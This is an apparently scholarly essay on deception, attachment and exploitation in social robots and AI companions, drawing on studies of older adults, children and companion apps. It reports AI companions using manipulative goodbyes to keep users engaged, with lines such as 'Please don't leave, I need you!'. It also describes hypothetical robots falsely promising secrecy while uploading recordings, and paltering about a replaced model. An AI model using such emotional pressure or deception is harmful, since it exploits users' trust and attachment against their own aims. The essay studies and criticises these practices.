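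Winkle and colleagues conclude that the ethical risk is fairly low and that users should be able to choose how humanlike their robot is. This seems reasonable for the adults they tested, none of whom belonged to a vulnerable group. But the participants met Pepper only once, for a purpose they agreed with, and the laboratory group heard about the possible deception before judging it. The results show what people think of a pretence they know about, and anyone who believed that Pepper cared would have had no reason to report a deception.

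*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested Danaher's three categories in a survey of 498 people. Each person read one short story, without meeting a robot, and rated the behaviour of the robot in it from −100 (disapprove) to 100 (approve). In one story, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon, much like the carers' white lies described in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023). The average approval was 23. In another, a robot helping to move a couch complained that it would be sore the next day, so a colleague told it to stop and found someone else to help. The average was −39. In the third, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home, and the average was −75.

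People's disapproval depended on more than how deceptive they found the behaviour. They rated the lie about the husband and the complaint about soreness as almost equally deceptive, at 62 and 60 out of 100, but approved only of the lie. Their justifications suggest why, since many said that the lie protected the woman from distress. This fits the Sharkeys' view that effects matter most. Danaher's view of superficial states fits the results less well, because 55% of those who read about the sore robot called its behaviour deceptive.

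The stories differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The filming was also an invasion of privacy, and the robot that complained of soreness left its work to someone else, whereas Pepper's pretended interest helped people do what they had come to do. The results might have been different if the robot had complained but kept lifting.

About 80% of those who read about the filming thought someone besides the robot had been deceptive, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. About a quarter of those who read about the pretended soreness thought so. People can evidently recognize deception by whoever is using a robot, at least when the robot is a nameless cleaner and someone obviously benefits from a secret camera. This would be harder with a robot they had known for a year.

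### Five things a robot might say

The accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to particular remarks, of which "I'm Hugo" is the simplest. People give things names, and nobody thinks that a ship called *Elizabeth* is a woman. The Sparrows, the Sharkeys and Danaher would all probably accept the remark, and it is consistent with the fiction defence. If a company uses the name to hide a change of ownership, the concealment deceives Walter and the name only contributes to it.

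"I remember your dog" is true, in an ordinary sense, if Walter once told Hugo about his spaniel, Bess, and the software can still find and use what he said. It is false if the record is gone and the language model produces the sentence because a friend would say it. Danaher's test of consistency works well here because Walter can ask the dog's name. The Sparrows would worry that he might take the right answer as proof that Hugo cares, as one participant did in the study by Tejwani and colleagues. The Sharkeys would also worry that he might overestimate the robot's abilities. If Hugo remembers a dog from seventy years ago, Walter may wrongly assume that it also remembers his warfarin.

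The accounts disagree most about "I missed you". The Sparrows would reject it however much it cheered Walter up. The Sharkeys would call it deceptive if he believed it, and then ask what he did as a result, such as cancelling a holiday to avoid leaving Hugo alone. Danaher would usually accept it if the rest of the robot's behaviour fitted. On the fiction defence, it is a character's line, and many adults would hear it that way. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, accepts that whether deception is acceptable depends on context, but says that robots should not mimic intentional states. That would rule out "I missed you" and, read strictly, "I remember your dog".

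Even by Danaher's standard, the evidence for "I missed you" is poor. People who miss someone usually behave differently while he is away, for example by ringing the hospital or asking his daughter how he is. A language model produces words only when other software sends it text, so unless the designers added something, Hugo did nothing during Walter's week in hospital. Danaher might call Hugo's affection incomplete rather than false, but that would not support "I missed you", which is a claim about that week.

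Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a woman falls in love with a man whose letters somebody else has written. Similarly, if a company schedules its robots to say "I missed you" to customers who have been using them less, the message comes from the company, which wants their business.

Suppose next that the company replaces Hugo's language model overnight. When Walter asks why Hugo is a little brisk, Hugo replies, "I am the same robot as yesterday." This is true of the plastic, the serial number and the stored memories, but it misleads Walter about what he wants to know, which is whether he can rely on Hugo as he did before. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account Danaher discusses, call this paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. If the answer protects the company from awkward questions, it would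 also count as hidden state deception. For the Sparrows, it would be a small case of Nozick's machine, because Walter wants advice from an adviser he has tested and only believes he is getting it.

However, perhaps nobody meant to mislead him. The new model inherits Hugo's prompt and memories. Unless a developer adds a note about the update, it has no information that it replaced another model, so it will naturally say that it is the same. Danaher's definition of deception may not cover this case, because it requires the signal to serve an ulterior end. The Sharkeys' definition fits better, because Walter has a false belief whether or not anyone intended it. The fiction defence doesn't help, because Walter can't see that the model has changed, whereas soap opera viewers can see that a part has been recast and agree to carry on.

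"I won't tell anyone" is the one remark that all the accounts condemn if the robot is uploading recordings. Suppose Beth says that she hates her new school, and her robot promises to keep it secret while sending the recording to the company's server. Her belief is false, the company might use what she said to sell her things, and the robot has hidden an ability from a child who thinks it is her friend. The recording really leaves the house, even if the robot's character keeps the secret in the story. Clark and Fischer's own theory doesn't let the company excuse itself by saying that the character told nobody, because it holds the designers, makers and owners responsible for the robot.

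### Borrowed voices and stereotypes

A persona can also mislead people when everything the robot says is true. Clark and Fischer describe a 1997 experiment by Nass, Moon and Green, in which a computer taught people facts in a male or a female voice. Afterwards, people thought the male-voiced computer knew more about technology and the female-voiced one knew more about romance. A voice can therefore distort trust, just as a pleasant manner can. If Hugo's deep voice makes Walter more confident in what Hugo says about drugs, Walter is relying on a stereotype, because the same model would give the same advice in any voice.

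*On the Flexibility of Robot Social Identity Performance*, by Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, describes how designers signal gender through a robot's name, hair, body shape, way of speaking and job. Designers may not be able to avoid the issue, since people tend to assign a gender even to robots with very few such cues. Designers also have an incentive to use whichever cues work. For example, *Human-robot dynamics*, by Boch and Thomas, cites a review which found that people may see a feminine robot as less threatening than a masculine one.

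But these cues often work because of a prejudice. Winkle, Jackson and colleagues imagine a designer who reads that people find female voices helpful and male voices authoritative, and so gives a robot a female voice for sympathy and a male one for instructions. Users might well like the robot, but every conversation would reinforce the idea that women comfort people and men tell them what to do. UNESCO made a similar criticism of digital assistants with female voices in its report *I'd Blush if I Could*. A robot with a stable persona could reinforce that idea in a child like Beth every day for years.

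None of this requires anyone to believe that the robot is a woman, so a gendered voice is not deceptive in itself. The voice also harms people who never agreed to take part in the fiction. Walter may know exactly what his robot is and enjoy its obliging female voice, but that doesn't help the nurse whose patients expect her to be obliging too. The harm is therefore not excused by users knowing that the persona is a fiction, or by surveys of what they find acceptable. Of the accounts above, the Sharkeys' covers the problem best, because it counts harm to society as well as to the user.

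UNESCO suggested asking people to choose a voice when they first switch a device on, though many may choose the stereotypical one. Designers could instead work against the stereotype. In an earlier experiment, Winkle and colleagues made a female robot more credible by having it argue back rather than submit. But they found a feminist robot difficult to design and warn that it could marginalise the women it was meant to support. They recommend involving the people whose identity a robot borrows, especially those missing from the design team.

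### Which parts of a persona deceive in themselves

The Sparrows proposed a test for robots in aged care. Researchers would give a representative group of older people full information, time to deliberate and access to both roboticists and critics, and then ask whether they wanted the robots. The Sparrows expected the group to refuse most of the roles roboticists had in mind. A company can test a single part of a persona in a similar way, by asking whether it would still work on a listener who knew everything the company knows.

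A robot's promise to keep Beth's secrets works only because she doesn't know about the recordings. She would stop confiding in it as soon as she learned of them. The same is true when a robot answers Walter's question about its advice with "I am the same robot as yesterday," or comments on an exercise it can't see. All three are deceptive in themselves, because each gives a false impression of what the machine does or who is behind it, and people rely on that impression. A company could remove them and keep the rest of the persona. Hugo could say in its usual voice that its software changed on Tuesday and that Walter should check its advice about medicines again.

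A name, a familiar voice, a steady manner and an accurate memory would all keep their appeal even if the user knew everything about the robot. Walter could know exactly how Hugo works and still like being asked about his tomatoes. These features deceive only in some contexts, such as when a company keeps them constant so that he won't notice a change he would want to know about, or when he takes them as evidence of skill or affection.

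The effect of pretended feelings also depends on context, but more on the listener than on the company. Pepper's encouragement worked on people who knew the robot felt nothing. Walter might be just as happy to hear "I missed you" after somebody explained that Hugo had done nothing all week, or he might feel foolish for having believed it, and a designer who doesn't know him can't tell which.

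## How attachment forms and how it can be exploited

Walter may have missed Hugo while in hospital, even if he knows that Hugo did nothing during that time. People can become attached to a machine without believing anything false about it, so a company could take advantage of Walter's fondness without deceiving him.

### From contact to habit

Attachment usually begins with repeated contact, so it can start without a designed persona. Owners see a robot vacuum cleaner cross the same kitchen every day, and those who name it give it a character themselves. *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (Scheutz, 2011) suggests that people credit even simple household robots with some agency because the robots seem to decide what to do.

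People also have to recognise the robot as the one they met yesterday. They can recognise a vacuum cleaner by its look, but Walter recognises Hugo mainly by its voice, name and manner. If the company changed all three every week, he would probably be slower to grow fond of it.

Then he starts to confide in it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes users who came to depend on a chatbot for advice after telling it their problems and repeatedly receiving support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some users a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and others one that didn't. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on their attachment. A warm manner made even chatbots without a memory seem to know their users better. So at this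 stage a steady manner may matter more to attachment than an accurate memory.

People become more attached to a robot that seems to need them or feel affection for them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on the companion app Replika, whose dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they must meet. A robot vacuum stuck under the sofa also seems to need help, but anyone can give it. Only a robot with a persona can tell Walter that it needs him in particular, and it has to keep up that claim before he will arrange his day around it.

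The last step is habit, but people can form a habit of using a machine that has no character, so daily use is poor evidence of attachment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

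### Telling attachment, dependence and exploitation apart

Walter is attached to Hugo if he cares about this robot in particular. We could see this if Hugo broke and Walter asked for a repair instead of an equally good replacement. There is nothing wrong with that, and people feel the same way about old cars.

Emotional dependence is attachment so strong that using the robot, or being without it, harms a person's wellbeing or other relationships. Walter would show it if he gave up his Thursday card game to stay with Hugo, or couldn't sleep while Hugo was away for repair.

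Exploitation depends on what the company does with the user's attachment. It shows in how the robot behaves, particularly when the user's interests conflict with the company's. If a robot is cheerful all year and starts pleading on the day its user tries to cancel his subscription, the company is probably exploiting him.

Dependence and exploitation can occur separately. Walter might depend on a robot even if its maker does everything it can to get him out of the house. A company could also exploit his mild fondness for a robot to sell him a single upgrade he doesn't need, without making him dependent.

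### Scheutz's one-sided bonds

Scheutz argues that robots make this kind of exploitation easy because they can trigger affection without having the feelings that would restrain a person who received it. Human emotions evolved among creatures that all had them. If Ruth talked her father into buying something useless, she would feel guilty, and that usually restrains her. A robot that triggered Walter's affection would feel no guilt. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a personal robot and uses its owner's trust to sell products.

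Scheutz proposes building robots with emotional mechanisms that could eventually give them feelings about themselves and others. This remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis, because plenty of swindlers are capable of guilt, and whoever controls a robot's software could presumably switch its guilt off. The hacker is also unnecessary to the story, because the company already has the access a hacker would need to steal. Its employees can feel guilt, but the person who sets the sales target may not, because they never meet Walter.

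Scheutz later helped write a more balanced review, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022). It lists companionship, wellbeing and easier interaction among the possible benefits of attachment, and one-sided bonds and subconscious influence among the risks. It recommends rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits, which seems more realistic than trying to prevent attachment to something people talk to every day.

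### What the chatbot trials found

The best controlled evidence on these bonds comes from chatbots, which have no body. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Emotional dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5.

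For a given amount of use, people who heard either voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These results count against the simple idea that people depend more on a chatbot the more humanlike and intimate it is.

The participants who talked longest each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But they chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left anyone lonelier than they would have been without it. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who chat for hours.

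Kirk and colleagues tested warmth more directly with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions by adding a vector to the model's activations. These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that joked, claimed feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people were about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this difference grew over time. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

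People became most attached when the persona was moderately warm, and the most effusive version put them off. A company that wants attached customers would therefore do better with a persona that seems fairly normal, and Ruth would also find that harder to object to.

Kirk and colleagues compare their result to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern. That figure includes people who had a cold chatbot, and the rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Comparing warm and cold chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm one instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

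Guingrich and Graziano did have a comparison group, which played word games instead of chatting with Replika. Among the 155 people who completed the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who had wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika, and participants who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They mostly thought these effects were good.

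*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of these studies but is the least controlled. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association. But the researchers measured time with people and current chatbot use in the same survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends before they turned to the app.

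### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot rather than leaving right away. A company can also tell from a goodbye when it is about to lose someone's attention.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each app's character and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative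 replies.

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults who had talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. When Jessie said an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it said, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

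Curiosity explained much of the effect of the teasing message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain either. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

The extra time was short, and these people had known Jessie for 15 minutes. In a further experiment, the teasing message worked equally well after five minutes. So the tactic doesn't need a bond, and the experiments can't show how strongly it would affect someone who has one. Guilt had no effect here, but Walter has known Hugo for a year and might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

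### What a body may add

Nobody has run a comparable trial with robots. The ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS (2024) called for large, long-term studies of the relationships people form with social robots in realistic conditions. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) gives the lack of evidence on long-term effects as a reason for its field study of attachment with older adults.

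A body might strengthen a bond because the robot shares a room and a routine with its user. It also makes new kinds of pressure possible. One of the messages De Freitas and colleagues tested was "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave". Jessie could only type this, but a robot could stand in the doorway. Hugo could also begin its appeal when it saw Walter reach for his coat, before he had said anything.

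On the other hand, Hugo stays at home when Walter goes to his card game, whereas a chatbot on his phone could message him during the game. Fang and colleagues also found that the voices they tested made people slightly less dependent than text did, so we shouldn't assume that every added human feature makes a bond stronger or more harmful.

### Why a company may want a persona that is hard to leave

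Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and all three bring in more when customers stay. Flourish, which produced no manipulative farewells, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This contrast is what one would expect if the business model made the difference, but one app isn't enough to prove that it did.

Customer complaints may not correct the problem. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked whether they would stop using such an app. The needy message raised their intention to quit from 46 to 70 out of 100. With the teasing message, which had kept people longest, it was 43. A company that watched its figures would probably drop the needy message and keep the teasing one.

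This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. As Kirk and colleagues point out, developers typically train models on the answers people prefer in single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. Such training can produce a persona that people want to return to even if it doesn't benefit them over a month.

Robots also cost money to keep running. In Literary Hub's *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future*, an excerpt from the 2021 book *The New Breed*, the robot ethicist Kate Darling describes Sony's robot dog Aibo, which cost $2,899.99 and needed a cloud subscription that was free for three years. Sony had not announced the price after that. Darling asks whether it would reflect the cost of the servers or what a family would pay to keep its companion running. She also cites the legal scholar Woody Hartzog's imaginary vacuum cleaner, Rocco,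 which looks up with big, sad eyes and asks its family for a software upgrade.

The makers of the Familiar, the furry robot whose personality is meant to develop with the relationship, showed a prototype in May 2026 and say they have avoided these incentives. The robot is supposed to come over and invite its owner to get up if they have been staring at a phone for too long. According to Banino, co-founder Ira Renfrew says the company has no business model that profits from people's time with the robot. Renfrew's measure of success is whether owners become more connected to their lives, "not more attached to the machine".

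This is a good measure, and the company could apply it by asking owners how often they see friends before they get a Familiar and again a year later. But a company can profit from attachment without profiting from each minute of use. The makers expect the robot to cost about as much as owning a pet, and most of the cost of a pet comes after the purchase. If owners pay by the month, the company will earn more from a robot they can't bear to give up, even if they rarely play with it. A personality that has developed in one household would be especially hard to give up, because a rival's robot would have to start again. The Familiar is expected to go on sale in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects its owners.

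### Turkle, Darling and the relief of loneliness

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, would object to such a robot even if the company never exploited anyone. She has studied robots as well as chatbots, and in 2001 observed some sixty children with the robots Kismet and Cog, according to Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship*. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), an interview about the new book *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle argues that a machine can only pretend to have empathy, and that many people now find this "empathy enough". They then start to judge friends and relatives by the machine's standard. Ruth may begin to seem difficult because Hugo is never tired or cross.

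The trials support part of this. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who saw the chatbot as a friend also saw less of other people, though we can't tell which came first. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. If pretended empathy were enough for them, the feeling of being understood should have held up better. They seem to have kept wanting something that satisfied them less and less, which is a different reason to worry.

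Darling compares robots with animals instead of people. A dog can't understand Walter's debts, but few people would call him deluded for loving it or expect it to replace Ruth. By this comparison, a robot could be one attachment among many. Darling still thinks companies could exploit that attachment. Americans spent nearly $37 billion on pet food and treats in 2019, partly because marketers learned to appeal to owners' feelings. Darling blames the technology less than a society that puts corporate gain ahead of human flourishing.

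The comparison with pets helps show that not every one-sided bond is a mistake, but companies don't control pets the way they can control robots. A pet food company can advertise to Walter but can't make his dog whine for the expensive brand, whereas Hugo's manufacturer can program Hugo to make that kind of appeal. Unlike a robot, a dog also has to go out twice a day, so its owner meets the neighbours.

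AI companions seem to relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to an AI companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 in a control group. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. But the trials that lasted three or four weeks found no benefit when they compared a companion with word games, or a warm chatbot with a cold one. Perhaps each conversation helps for an hour or two, but the benefit doesn't accumulate.

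Relief doesn't rule out dependence either. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of chatbot users, "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. For an older man who lives alone, an hour's relief every evening may well be worth having, and it would be harsh to deny it to him because a machine provides it. But that relief doesn't justify the company getting him to give up his card game.

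### A test for exploitation

A robot exploits a bond when its persona uses the bond against the user's own aims. Suppose Walter is putting on his coat to go and play cards, and his robot, Hugo, says, "I get so lonely when you're out." The remark makes it harder for Walter to go, and it works only because he cares about Hugo. It therefore exploits the bond, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. "Have a good game, and tell me who won" would rely on the same bond but make it easier for him to leave.

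The test allows some pressure. If Walter would rather watch television than do his knee exercises, Hugo might say, "Do five more for me." The request goes against what Walter wants at that moment but serves an aim he chose with his physiotherapist. It passes as long as Walter can change the aim and Hugo will then stop asking.

A person's aims are harder to identify when the bond changes them. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people want more AI companionship in future. Walter might stop playing cards because he now prefers Hugo's company, even if Hugo says nothing to keep him at home. Ruth could compare this with what he said he wanted before he had the robot, and ask him again when Hugo is out of the room. He may just have lost interest in cards. But if he says he misses his friends and doesn't like to leave Hugo alone, the persona is keeping him from something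 he wants.

A company could apply the test to its own subscriptions by showing some volunteers a plain notice that their subscription ends on Friday and having the robot ask others not to let it be switched off. Both messages contain the same information. If more people renew after the robot's plea, and many of them later say they had meant to cancel, the company should use the plain notice.

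## Children and robots presented as friends

Ruth can compare what Walter wants now with what he wanted before he had Hugo. Beth's parents would find this harder, because a child who has had a robot since she was small has no settled earlier aims to compare with. Companies have also told her from the start that the robot is her friend. Whether this misleads her depends on what she thinks a robot friend is.

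### What children believe about a robot

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment that Clark and Fischer cite. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, interacted with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, asked for help with a ball in its way and played a guessing game. When it asked for a hug, 94% of the children gave it one.

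Then an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn to guess and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair, and the experimenter said Robovie was just a robot. Robovie said its feelings were hurt and, at the closet door, that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in anyway, and a colleague interviewed the child for 50 minutes. The table gives the share of children who agreed with each statement.

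| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie should have a vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Nobody can own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

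The children judged Robovie differently from a person. Almost all (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all said it was fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, under which a child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's welfare. For Robovie, 31% of the children met this standard, compared with 74% for a person. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and the rest would not choose, including one who called it "half living, half not".

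However, Robovie told the children that it had feelings shortly before the researchers asked them whether it did. The percentages therefore measure what children believe about a robot that pleads well, and a quieter robot might have persuaded fewer of them. Robovie could not have pleaded like this by itself in 2012. Today, a robot with a language model could improvise a similar speech in any home if its prompt gave it a character that was afraid of the dark.

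Clark and Fischer's theory of robots as depictions suggests that the children may only have been playing along. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, partly because of a 2010 study by Rachel Severson, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a toy could feel. Her subjects admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but not about a robot dinosaur. This is fairly strong evidence because Severson asked about pretence directly.

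Younger children can nevertheless separate a character from the person behind it. MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* describes a 2013 preschool visit in which a researcher spoke through a small fluffy robot called Mox. Afterwards she showed the children how she had controlled it and let them try. One boy then asked to teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When she asked whether he meant her, he said he meant the robot. If an adult explains to Beth how her robot works, she may likewise believe the explanation and still treat the robot as her friend.

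### When children learn what a robot lacks

Several early experiments had similar results. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* examined whether children perceive a robot differently if an adult introduces it as a machine rather than as a friend. The children described its mental abilities similarly either way, according to van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. They also cite a study in which children watched someone program a robot and still thought it had free will.

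Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations had covered the wrong subject. Children can accept that people build and control a robot and still believe that it has a mind, so facts about motors and programs may not change that belief. They therefore tested an explanation of the mental abilities a robot lacks, with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. She told half the children what the robot lacked, such as feelings, self-awareness and an understanding of other people, and talked to the others for just as long about something else. After the story, for instance, she told the first group that robots can say only what is in their computer, and the second that fairy tales often have dragons in them.

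The explanations made the robot seem less humanlike to children, lowering its average rating from 3.5 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. Children also found it less alive and less like themselves, and trusted it less (3.89 instead of 4.33 out of 5). They felt almost as close to it (3.75 instead of 3.89), and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the results are also compatible with a fall in closeness of nearly 0.4, almost as large as the fall in trust.

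Two later experiments, also with robots that predate today's language models, differed in how children learned about the robot. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao, and some of them could see that a person was operating it. Those children thought the robot was less independent and less humanlike than the others did, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human mental abilities or left this out. The children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

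So children do seem to feel somewhat less close to a robot when they are told about its limits, at least when the robot itself tells them. A University of Amsterdam (2021) article about van Straten's doctoral research had reported her more optimistic conclusion that children may consider a robot a potential friend whatever they know about its limits, and that robots might therefore bring the benefits of friendship without deceiving anyone. The 2023 result doesn't refute this, because children who feel less close to a robot may still like it a good deal. But it does give companies a commercial reason not to have their robots mention those limits.

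The loss of trust is easier to accept. Van Straten and colleagues defined trust as belief in someone's honesty and goodwill, and a robot has neither in the way a friend does. A child who believes a little less in Nao's goodwill has a more accurate view of the robot, and trust was still high, averaging 3.89 out of 5.

The adult's explanation was true of Nao because someone had written its story and stored it in its computer beforehand. If Beth's robot runs on a language model, nobody has written its stories, so her parents would instead have to say something like "a program makes up what it says, and it doesn't know whether it's true". No experiment described here has tested that sentence on a child. It is also harder to understand, since a machine that makes things up may sound more like a person than one that plays back a recording.

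### Giving the robot a past

Designers who want children to feel close to a robot often give it a backstory, which need not be false. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, tested one that was mostly true. Their robot, Tega, met 86 children aged 3 to 8 for about 20 minutes each, operated by an experimenter at a laptop in the room. Some children heard that Tega often had trouble hearing because its ears were under its fur, and that they should speak clearly and be patient. Tega then told them much the same. Separately, the robot matched the speed, pitch and volume of its speech to the child's voice for some children.

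The backstory made children more willing to say that they would be good friends with a robot that can't hear well, but not measurably more willing to give Tega a sticker or look at an extra picture with it. Children who had both the backstory and the matching voice used the most new words when they retold Tega's story. But the backstory did not help children recognise the words in a test, and the children whose robot did not match their voices recognised slightly more. According to the paper's abstract, the combination also made children copy the robot's phrases more and comply more with a request, but the results section reports no significant difference in either.

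The benefits were therefore modest, but telling children that a robot has trouble hearing is still a good idea. Speech recognition fails, particularly with children, and Beth will be less upset when her robot mishears "Biscuit" if she already knows about its hearing. She also learns from the story that the robot makes mistakes. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal admit that another part of the persona, Tega's supposed interest in stories and conversation, was deceptive. A designer could keep the poor hearing, drop the supposed interests, and see whether children noticed.

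### Whether friendship helps children learn

The strongest reason for tolerating some pretence is that children may learn more from a robot they feel close to. Kory Westlund's *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots* describes a study in which 49 children played storytelling and conversation games with the robot Tega eight times over a spring term. With half of them, Tega acted as if it were building a relationship by mirroring the child's voice and some emotions, referring back to stories they had told together and choosing stories to suit the child. With the others, it was just as friendly and expressive but did none of these things.

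Children with the relationship-building robot felt closer to it, told it more about themselves and said goodbye to it more often. Children who felt closer to the robot also learned more words, especially if they had the relationship-building version. This fits the theory that friendship helps learning, but it is a correlation, and a confident, talkative child might both warm to the robot and pick up words quickly. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) explored the same link among 17 preschool children aged 4 to 6, too few to separate these explanations.

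Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, comparing the same lessons from a robot that claimed to have feelings and from one that didn't. They studied 52 children aged 9 and 10 in Chicago schools. Over two weeks, a Misty II robot, running on a language model without a hidden operator, gave 35 of the children four lessons each on solving problems with other people. The other 17 had only their usual classes. With about half of the 35, the robot told the example stories as things that had happened to it, and mentioned its friends and emotions. With the rest, it told them as stories about other people and said that it had no friends or emotions.

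Of the 17 children who had the fictional robot, 14 said it had friends. Of the 18 who had the factual one, 15 answered "maybe", even though that robot had told them it had no friends.

On a nine-point test, the average rose from 5.7 to 7.2 with the fictional robot, from 4.7 to 6.9 with the factual one and from 4.8 to 5.2 without a robot. Wright and colleagues conclude that the two robots taught equally well, but their figures are also consistent with the factual robot teaching better. The share of the possible improvement that children achieved was 14 percentage points higher with the factual robot than with the fictional one, with a 90% confidence interval from 11 points lower to 39 points higher. The fiction may have made no difference or done some harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

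The study found no difference in closeness either, but it measured closeness mainly by asking whether the robot seemed like a teacher, a fellow student or something in between. With so few children, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

It is less clear whether the children got on better with other people afterwards. Their ratings of their own self-control, social awareness and sense of belonging in class did not change significantly. Neither did their teachers' ratings, but the teachers completed both sets for only 24 of the 52 children. Two weeks is also a short time to change how a child behaves in the playground. So far, the evidence shows that a robot can teach children the steps for settling a quarrel, whether or not it is presented as having a life of its own, but nobody has shown that the children then quarrel less. MIT Media Lab also points out that in some studies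 children learned more from human tutors than from robots, so a robot's lessons are most useful where a child would otherwise have no individual teaching.

### When the robot is wrong

In the last two of the four lessons, which were about judging possible solutions, children with the factual robot used the lesson's ideas much more in what they said than children with the fictional robot did. Wright and colleagues suggest that children may have been reluctant to criticise a choice the fictional robot had described as its own, for fear of hurting its feelings. If so, the persona discouraged the criticism that these lessons required.

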